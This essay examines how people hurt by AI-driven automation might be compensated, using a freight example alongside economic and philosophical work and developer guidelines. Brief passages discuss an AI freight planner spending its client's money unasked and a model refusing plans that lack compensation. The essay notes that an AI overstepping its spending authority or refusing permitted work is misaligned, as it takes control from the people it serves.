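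Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers whether or not AI caused the layoff. It typically pays about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. A driver who was out of work for that long would get about $11,000, and then nothing to make up for lower pay in his next job. Only 26% of unemployed Americans in 2022 had applied for benefits since leaving their last job, according to official figures cited in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao 2026), though some of the rest had quit or had never worked and so would not have qualified.

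### Sharing the profits

Another idea is that AI companies should promise in advance to share very large profits. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a binding pledge that would take effect only if a company's yearly profits became enormous compared with the world economy. They gave an example of how much it might owe:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
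|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268bn, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it would owe about $488bn, just under 10% of its profit. In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size, a company would owe nothing on the first $120bn of annual profit. One that made $200bn would owe $800m.

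O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because the pledge would cost little in expectation and could win over employees, customers and governments. But a company that expects to owe the money has the least reason to sign, and the pledge would not bind its rivals. No leading developer seems to have adopted it. OpenAI had a related rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and sent anything above that to its parent charity. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the charity an ordinary stake of about 26%. The Windfall Trust, which now works on the economics of AI, shares its name with one of the payment schemes sketched in 2020. Its *Brief #14* cites a forecast that Anthropic would become profitable only in the third quarter of 2026, so a pledge based on profits would have paid nobody yet.

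A pledge to share profits would also fail to compensate the drivers. The gain from cheaper freight goes to households through lower prices, and a developer facing strong competition might earn very little from it. Even if the developer made large profits, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to go to the common good of humanity, which would not necessarily make up for any particular person's loss.

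### When AI can leave everyone better off

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, set out the conditions under which a new technology can be a Pareto improvement. They began with an ideal world in which people can insure themselves before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Workers would buy cover against falling wages, and when AI arrived the winners would compensate them under a contract both sides had wanted. Real insurers can't offer this cover. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented, and by the time people can describe AI well enough to insure against it, the risk and the premium are already high.

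Without such insurance, whether everyone can benefit depends on the cost of moving money from winners to losers. If transfers cost nothing and markets work well, a technology that raises output can always benefit everyone, provided that somebody makes the transfers. Full compensation becomes impossible when transfers cost too much, as it does for the drivers once raising a dollar costs more than an extra 60 cents. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that workers who cannot be fully compensated would be rational to oppose the technology.

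If markets work badly, even free transfers may not be enough. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods cut food prices and farmers' incomes. Farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they bought fewer goods from city factories, so city workers ended up worse off too.

Korinek and Stiglitz thought that governments could usually find a combination of policies that made AI a Pareto improvement, because they can change patent rules and other institutions as well as taxes. But they were thinking of broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. They accepted that strict Pareto improvements are very difficult to find when one counts every person, if only because each successful innovator hurts a competitor.

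### The smallest tax that would do it

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculated how large a tax would have to be to compensate workers harmed by AI. Their model has three kinds of workers. AI can replace some, such as routine coders, while others, such as machine-learning engineers, help to build it. As AI improves, the replaceable workers' pay falls with the price of AI, and the builders' pay rises faster than output. The pay of everyone else, such as teachers and doctors, rises in line with output, so Jackson and Kanik leave them out of the tax calculations. The government taxes the builders and gives the money to the replaceable workers.

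The table uses one of their simplest settings, with equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers, and everyone starting on $50,000. AI productivity is 1 at the point where firms first find AI worth using.

| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that keeps the others at $50,000 | Tax on builders that gives everyone the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
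| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | $33,333 | $75,000 | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

As AI improves, the tax needed for a Pareto improvement rises to 25% and then falls, because the replaceable workers never need more than $50,000 each in compensation while the builders' pay keeps growing. The tax needed for equal incomes keeps rising. A government that only wants to avoid making anyone worse off could therefore cut the tax after that peak, while one that wants equal incomes would have to keep raising it.

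Jackson and Kanik also considered a single company that controls AI. Taxing its profits would not cover workers' losses at first, because when firms have only just begun to use AI, the company sells little of it but the wages of every replaceable worker are already falling. In the setting used for the table, profits cover the losses only once AI productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government would also have to tax the builders.

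The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax, so raising money costs nothing extra. This assumption matters most in the early years. In the table's setting, the builders' gain divided by the other workers' loss equals the square root of AI productivity. When productivity is 1.21, each builder gains $5,000 and each replaceable worker loses $4,545. If raising a dollar costs another 30 cents, compensating each replaceable worker costs $5,909, and no tax can leave everyone at least as well off as before. Full compensation becomes possible when productivity passes 1.69. If a fifth of the payments also fail to reach the workers who lost out, productivity has to reach about 2.6. People who lose their jobs early may therefore be the hardest to compensate, even if AI eventually creates more than enough to compensate everyone.

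A government also has to be able to tax the winners. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, studied a country that buys its AI from abroad. If a foreign company supplies the region's freight system and charges enough to keep $40m of the $60m gain, the households gain $20m and the drivers still lose $30m. The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test for the world as a whole, but the region is $10m poorer, and its government may have no way to tax the company that gained.

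### Plans and proposals in 2026

Dynan and colleagues compared four scenarios for how AI might affect the US government's budget over thirty years, without saying how likely each was. In the most disruptive one, output ends up 35% higher, the share of adults who are working or looking for work falls by four percentage points, unemployment rises by two, and owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population get all the extra income. Government debt would then be below official projections by 49% of a year's output. That improvement is no larger than in a scenario with half as much extra growth, because the government would collect an estimated 15% of the new capital income, compared with about 26% of the top fifth's income overall. If the gains from AI go mainly to capital, the government would have to change the tax system to collect a larger share of them.

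They also calculated that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. In their milder job-loss scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time. Paying only those people $15,000 each would cost $45bn. Even if nine dollars in ten went to the wrong people, the bill would be $450bn, less than a tenth of the cost of paying everyone. The difficulty of identifying losers is therefore a weak argument for universal payments, although people may support them for other reasons.

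AI companies have also made proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital. Jackson and Kanik quote its examples, which include higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on corporate income and possibly on lasting returns from AI. OpenAI is making suggestions to legislators and has not promised to make the payments itself if they do nothing.

Anthropic published a three-stage plan, which the Windfall Trust summarises. With unemployment near 5%, the government would offer wage insurance and set up investment accounts, including shares in AI companies, that people could draw on while changing careers. At 10%, it would provide longer and more generous unemployment benefits. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, it would move towards a basic income for everyone and tax consumption, capital gains and the use of AI. The Windfall Trust objects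 that the government would pay for nearly all of this, although Anthropic says that AI companies should contribute their fair share. The Trust thinks that giving the public shares when Anthropic first sells stock would show how serious the company is, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

Chao describes proposals for an "AI dividend", partly as payment for the data people supplied to train the models. The proposals are modelled on Alaska's scheme, in which the state invests some of its oil and gas revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend from the returns. A dividend is cheap to administer because nobody has to prove a loss. But dividing $30m equally among the households and drivers would give each driver about $30 for a loss of $15,000.

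Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could revive a small, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance now, so that officials could expand it quickly if job losses grew. It could also pass a law that starts such a scheme automatically if unemployment stays above a set level. The Windfall Trust doubts that unemployment is the right measure, because employers may stop hiring young people long before they dismiss anyone, and some of those young people will give up looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed. A national trigger would also miss local losses. The 2,000 drivers are about 0.001% of the American labour force, so they could all lose their jobs with almost no effect on the national unemployment rate.

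## Should an AI have to compensate before it acts?

In most of these schemes, governments arrange payment after people have lost something. A company could instead tell the AI system that plans its freight to find the people a plan would make worse off and agree a payment with each of them before going ahead. Whether an AI could do this is separate from whether anyone should require it.

### Small bargains and private information

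Cheap AI agents would make some bargains possible. Suppose a haulier could save $10,000 a year by sending lorries down a street at night, and each of its 300 residents would put up with the noise for $20 a year. The payments would total $6,000, so everyone could gain. But if a human negotiator costs $50 per resident, the talks would cost $15,000 and the haulier wouldn't start them. AI agents that settled each deal for 10 cents would cost $30 in total. Pattison and colleagues expect that agents should soon be able to search, negotiate and transact for people across much of their online lives.

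Even if talks cost little, they would not show the haulier how much each resident really needs. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such ignorance can prevent worthwhile deals even when bargaining costs nothing. Their theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a deal would benefit both. No procedure can then guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless it brings in outside money or leaves someone expecting to lose by taking part.

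Suppose a company wants to buy out one driver. Its gain and his loss could each be anything from $0 to $30,000 a year, with every amount equally likely. Each writes down a figure, and if the company's offer is at least as high as the driver's demand, they settle halfway between the two. The driver does best to ask for $7,500 plus two-thirds of his loss, unless that loss is very high. The company does best to offer $2,500 plus two-thirds of its gain, unless that gain is very low. A driver who would lose $12,000 therefore asks for $15,500, and a company that would gain $18,000 offers $14,500. They make no deal, although one would have created $6,000 of value.

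In this example a deal happens only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $7,500, so 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still capture 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better here without outside money. Paying the driver the company's full gain of $18,000 and charging the company only the driver's loss of $12,000 would remove the incentive for either side to lie, but somebody else would have to supply the missing $6,000.

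The problem gets worse when many people must agree. Suppose the 2,000 drivers each lose between $10,000 and $40,000 a year, with an average of $25,000. Their losses total $50m and the households gain $60m, so the reorganisation is worthwhile. But each driver knows that his claim will hardly affect the total, so he may as well ask for $40,000. If they all do, they ask for $80m and the plan fails. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone in a group must consent, plans like this can become almost certain to fail as the group grows.

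An AI might reduce the problem by narrowing the range of possible losses. If payroll records showed that no driver could lose more than $20,000, the company could offer everyone $20,000 and they would all accept. A payment based on records also gives drivers no reason to exaggerate. But the records don't show how much each driver valued the work, which is the part of the loss that people disagree about most.

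### The principal's money

An AI system has no money of its own, so its principal has to fund any compensation. OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant and the user to agree in advance how far the assistant may act alone, including what it may spend. The assistant has to ask before exceeding those limits, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. It also must never act directly for the benefit of humanity unless someone has instructed it to. A freight planner that sent the drivers $30m on its own initiative would break these rules. The rules seem right, since a system that spends its client's money on whatever it considers fair may be wrong about fairness or be tricked.

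Pattison and colleagues, writing about access to websites, argue that an authorised agent only exercises rights its principal already has. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a haulier may not block a rival's depot, neither may its AI agent, and if the haulier may lawfully undercut the rival, so may the agent. Whether an AI should have to compensate people therefore depends mostly on whether its principal should. An AI can still weaken the principal's excuses, because a company that could once say it did not know who would lose, or had no practical way to reach them, can now ask its AI planner for a list of those people.

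### Asking first, or acting and paying

If the company is willing to pay, it could ask each driver's permission first, or it could act and then pay whatever a court or an office decides he has lost. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew this distinction in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it at a price its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, a person may take or destroy it if they pay a price that someone else sets. A property rule protects a homeowner's garden from a neighbour who wants it, while a liability rule protects it from a state that wants it for a road. Calabresi and Melamed added that the law forbids people to sell some things, such as their own freedom.

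In the freight example, the choice matters most if the drivers lose more than their pay. The table compares drivers who need only their lost wages as compensation with drivers who also value the work and need $40,000 a year, the figure used earlier.

| Rule | Each driver needs $15,000 | Each driver needs $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Goes ahead if they agree on a price from $15,000 to $30,000 | Does not go ahead |
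| Act, then pay lost wages | Goes ahead, and drivers break even | Goes ahead, and each driver is $25,000 short |
| Act without paying | Goes ahead, and each driver is $15,000 short | Goes ahead, and each driver is $40,000 short |

Asking first lets people put their own value on a loss, but worthwhile deals can fail. Acting without asking and then paying compensation avoids failed talks, but whoever sets the price may get it wrong. In the earlier example of one company and one driver, suppose the company could act without asking if it paid the average loss of $15,000. It would act whenever its gain was more than $15,000, which would capture 75% of the possible gain, but half the drivers would lose more than they received. Asking first captures 84% and leaves nobody worse off, so it is better if talks are free. The difference is worth about $470 per driver, so if talks cost more than that,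 acting and paying produces the larger total gain. The case for asking first is therefore stronger when AI agents can negotiate for pennies.

Asking people for their consent protects them only to the extent that they can refuse. Suppose the company may automate the freight whatever the drivers say. A driver who refuses its offer ends up with $30,000 a year, so he will accept a deal that leaves him with $31,000. He is then $14,000 a year worse off than before, even though he agreed.

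Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the same point about humanity as a whole. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people facing a far more capable AI, this could be less than they had before the AI existed. In Mohseni's model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, which the AI makes more productive. If it makes them four times as productive, people need a quarter of the stock to be as well off as before. But if failed talks would leave people with half their earlier welfare, they would accept any share above about 9.5%. The resulting deal could be peaceful and Pareto efficient and still leave people much worse off.

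In the model, people avoid this only if the AI needs something from them, they can do it serious harm, or it cares enough about their welfare. Mohseni assumes that people's bargaining power shrinks as AI improves, and most of the results treat all AI systems as a single party, which real systems may never be. But the driver example doesn't depend on those assumptions. An ask-first rule protects him only if someone, probably a court, will stop the company when he says no.

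### Why not allow any harm that someone pays for?

In his 1974 book on the limits of the state, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people may harm others as long as they compensate them. If the payment leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened, it is hard at first to see what they could still complain about.

One of Nozick's answers was that people would live in fear. Some people would accept a sum of money for a broken arm, but they would still dread it if anyone could break their arm at any time and pay them afterwards. Only those whose arms were broken would be paid, and everyone else would get nothing for their fear. Suppose the region let companies abolish any job as long as they paid the worker's losses. If 100,000 people in other trades would each pay $200 a year to be free of the worry that this would happen to them, the rule would cost them $20m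 a year, and compensating the drivers would not cover that. The true figure might be far smaller, because some people would worry much less if they trusted the payments.

Nozick also objected that full compensation gives the whole benefit of the exchange to whoever imposed it. If the households pay the drivers exactly $30m, the households keep the remaining $30m. If they needed the drivers' consent, the two sides might split that surplus equally, giving each driver $22,500 instead of $15,000. Nozick saw no general reason why people who weren't asked should receive only the lowest price they would have accepted.

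He did not conclude that people must always ask first. He was more willing to allow an act followed by compensation when nobody could know in advance whom it would affect, or when finding and asking those people would cost more than the act was worth. AI agents would make such cases rarer.

A rule that required people to ask before imposing any small risk on others would forbid most of ordinary life. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel notes that a very strong right against any intrusion would rule out slightly toxic pollution and planes flying overhead. Nozick saw this problem, but Sobel argues that even the most sophisticated attempts to avoid it while keeping the strong right have serious flaws. Most people accept that a surgeon has to ask before operating but a motorist need not ask every pedestrian before driving past.

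Nozick was writing about acts that violate a person's rights, such as assault and trespass. He did not think anyone has a right to keep their customers, so on his theory nobody owes the drivers anything. His arguments help the drivers only if losing a third of one's income can be as serious a wrong as trespass. They apply more directly to an AI agent that uses someone's land or private records without permission and offers to pay later.

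### Losses that money cannot make good

The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation in 1989. One gives people another means to the same ends, as when someone who has lost their sight receives a guide dog and audiobooks. The other helps them pursue different ends that would make them equally happy overall, as when the same person is sent on a cruise. Goodin thought the second kind inferior because people care about their particular projects and relationships, not only their total satisfaction. He concluded that imposing a loss is harder to justify when only the second kind is possible.

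On this view, the company could justify a driver's loss of wages by paying him the same amount, because wages are a means and money replaces them exactly. It would be harder to justify ending work he loves and paying for his holidays instead. If the reorganisation killed someone, neither kind of payment could compensate the victim.

Goodin's distinction explains why an offer of money sounds reasonable to a landlord but insulting to a widow. It could also block many projects if applied strictly, since nearly every new road spoils a view that somebody loved. But people do change their ends. A driver who retrains as a nurse may come to care about nursing as much as he once cared about driving, though he is more likely to do so if he chose the change. That is a reason to ask people before causing losses that money can't replace, and to act and pay compensation when money can replace what they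 lose.

### Four rules for the freight

An AI planner could follow any of four rules. It could refuse to make anyone worse off, go ahead whenever the winners could compensate the losers, go ahead only if the winners actually compensate them, or limit how much any one person may lose. The table assumes that the drivers lose only pay, that payments cost nothing to make, and that the limit is $5,000 a year.

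| Rule | Result | Driver's income | Household's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losers, no payments | Does not go ahead | $45,000 | $0 |
| Potential compensation | Goes ahead | $30,000 | $60 |
| Actual compensation | Goes ahead with a $30 levy | $45,000 | $30 |
| No loss above $5,000 | Goes ahead with a $20 levy | $40,000 | $40 |

Actual compensation is the fairest to the drivers, but it requires the planner to know each driver's whole loss. With a limit on losses, the planner only has to be fairly sure that nobody loses more than $5,000, so an error of a few hundred dollars in one driver's loss matters much less. The drivers still lose something, and somebody has to justify allowing a loss of $5,000 but not $6,000.

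A limit on its own would also allow the pointless harm described earlier, in which many people each lose just under the limit for almost no gain. A planner can avoid this by looking for the plan within the limit that has the largest total gain. If the households can't pay the drivers, a smaller reorganisation might still stay within the limit. For example, doing a third of the work might cost each driver $5,000 and save each household $20.

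### Training a model to respect a limit

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out how developers could train a model in this way. They describe each option by its features and give each person a weight for every feature, which measures how much that person likes or dislikes it. They then summarise a model's behaviour as an impact vector, a list showing how much more or less of each feature the model delivers than it would by choosing at random. If θₙ is the list of person n's weights and ψ is the impact vector, the person's welfare is:

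Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching impact and adding the results. The developer then looks for the ψ that gives the largest total welfare, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person, where bₙ is the lowest welfare the developer will accept for that person.

Suppose an AI freight planner makes many decisions about night deliveries and driverless lorries. Its impact on each issue is 1 if it always approves them, −1 if it always refuses and 0 if it picks at random. Ada's weights are 3 for night deliveries and 1 for driverless lorries. Ben, who lives beside the depot, has weights of −2 and 1.

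| Rule | Night deliveries | Driverless lorries | Ada's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Largest total with nobody below 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A randomly chosen person decides each case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a floor of 0, the planner approves night deliveries three times in four instead of always. Ben no longer loses, and the total falls by 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor like this works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here the floor has the same effect as counting Ben's welfare one and a half times.

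People could exploit the floor by exaggerating. If Ben claimed to dislike night deliveries twice as much as he does, the planner would refuse two-thirds of them, and his true welfare would rise from 0 to about 1.7. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case removes this temptation, because the rule ignores how strongly people feel. But for the same reason, it serves the drivers poorly. If the planner followed a random resident of the region, it would approve the reorganisation 99.8% of the time, because 99.8% of residents gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare when a few people care a great deal and most care a little.

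They also found a link to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. Developers ask many people which of two answers is better, pool their choices without recording who made them, and train the model on the result. In this framework, the trained model has on average the same effect on welfare as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen rater. Developers who train this way are therefore already choosing how to treat minorities, perhaps without noticing.

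Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rules on data about people's choices in kidney allocation, food donation, the trolley problem (whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash) and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some people did worse than they would have under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, learned from pooled feedback or followed random individuals. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person removed these losses but lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences, which greatly reduced everybody else's welfare.

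These results depend on the assumption that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of features. Adding features can capture more complicated preferences, but the floor doesn't protect anything a person cares about that the list leaves out, such as his standing among his colleagues. A floor of 0 also means only that a person is no worse off than if the model chose at random, so he could still be worse off than he is today. A driver's welfare could be above 0 even though the model cuts his pay, because it does so less often than a coin toss would. To protect what he has now, the developer would have to work out his welfare under the old system and use that as his floor.

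### When a model ignores unanimous preferences

Current training methods can fail a much weaker requirement, that a model should rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Economists call this Pareto optimality too, because it rules out choosing something that everyone likes less. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers so that the chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can give the higher score to the answer everyone likes less, even when its training error is as low as possible.

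Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a reward model can reverse a judge's preference. Suppose a judge scores answers on two qualities, valuing a unit of the first at 0.1 and a unit of the second at 1. Answer A has 1 unit of the first quality and none of the second. Answer B has none of either. Answer C has −0.01 units of the first and 0.01 of the second. A scores 0.1, C scores 0.009 and B scores 0, so the judge prefers C to B. But A differs from the others far more than B and C differ from each other, and almost all of that difference is in the first quality. If the reward model's weights can't exceed a certain size, it reduces its error most by putting nearly all of that weight on the first quality. It then scores C below B.

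Nobody has to impose that limit on the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy show that disagreement among judges keeps the weights small in much the same way, because each judge pulls them in a different direction. They treat principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language" as the judges. An answer could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist in two more complicated families of reward model, including simple neural networks. They also prove that for the simplest models, comparisons spread evenly in every direction, with equally large differences, can prevent it. Real training data will rarely be this even, but developers could bring it closer by choosing which answers they ask people to compare. The proofs show that training a model on people's preferences doesn't guarantee that it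 will respect even a unanimous preference, let alone a limit on each driver's loss. They don't show how often the problem occurs in chatbots that people use.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic asks Claude to avoid actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits, for people inside or outside the conversation. Its constitution for Claude lists factors that should affect how much weight a possible harm gets, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether it would happen anyway. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone has told it to do, and considers causing harm directly worse than helping someone else cause it.

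Anthropic's guidance is broader than the Kaldor–Hicks test because it asks Claude to consider more than money, but it gives no formula for combining the factors. If a haulier asked Claude to plan the reorganisation, the gains of $60m against losses of $30m would favour helping, while the severity of each loss and the drivers' lack of consent would count against it. Anthropic also warns Claude not to treat refusing as automatically safe, and a million households would miss out if Claude refused. Claude would probably help, and a thoughtful person in its position might well do the same.

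The list does not mention compensation. It arguably falls under severity, because a driver who gets his lost pay back has suffered a less severe harm. But a model might not consider it there, and Anthropic could easily add the question of whether anyone will make up the loss.

OpenAI relies more on instructions. It wants the assistant to obey users and developers unless a rule forbids the task, and to keep side effects small within the agreed task. The assistant should prefer methods that are easy to reverse and disrupt other people as little as possible. These rules on side effects do not include compensation either. An assistant following them would favour a plan that moved the drivers gradually over one that dismissed them in a week, if both met the haulier's goal. The drivers get much less protection if the haulier's goal is to cut its wage bill, since their loss is then the purpose of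 the plan and not a side effect.

A developer could go further, without letting its model spend anybody's money, by training it to estimate who would lose heavily from a plan, tell the principal, and offer a version that compensates them. The haulier could still decline. If the developer trained the model to refuse any plan without compensation, the haulier could switch to a competitor's model or to ordinary route-planning software, and the drivers would lose just as much. A law requiring hauliers to pay would apply whichever software they used.
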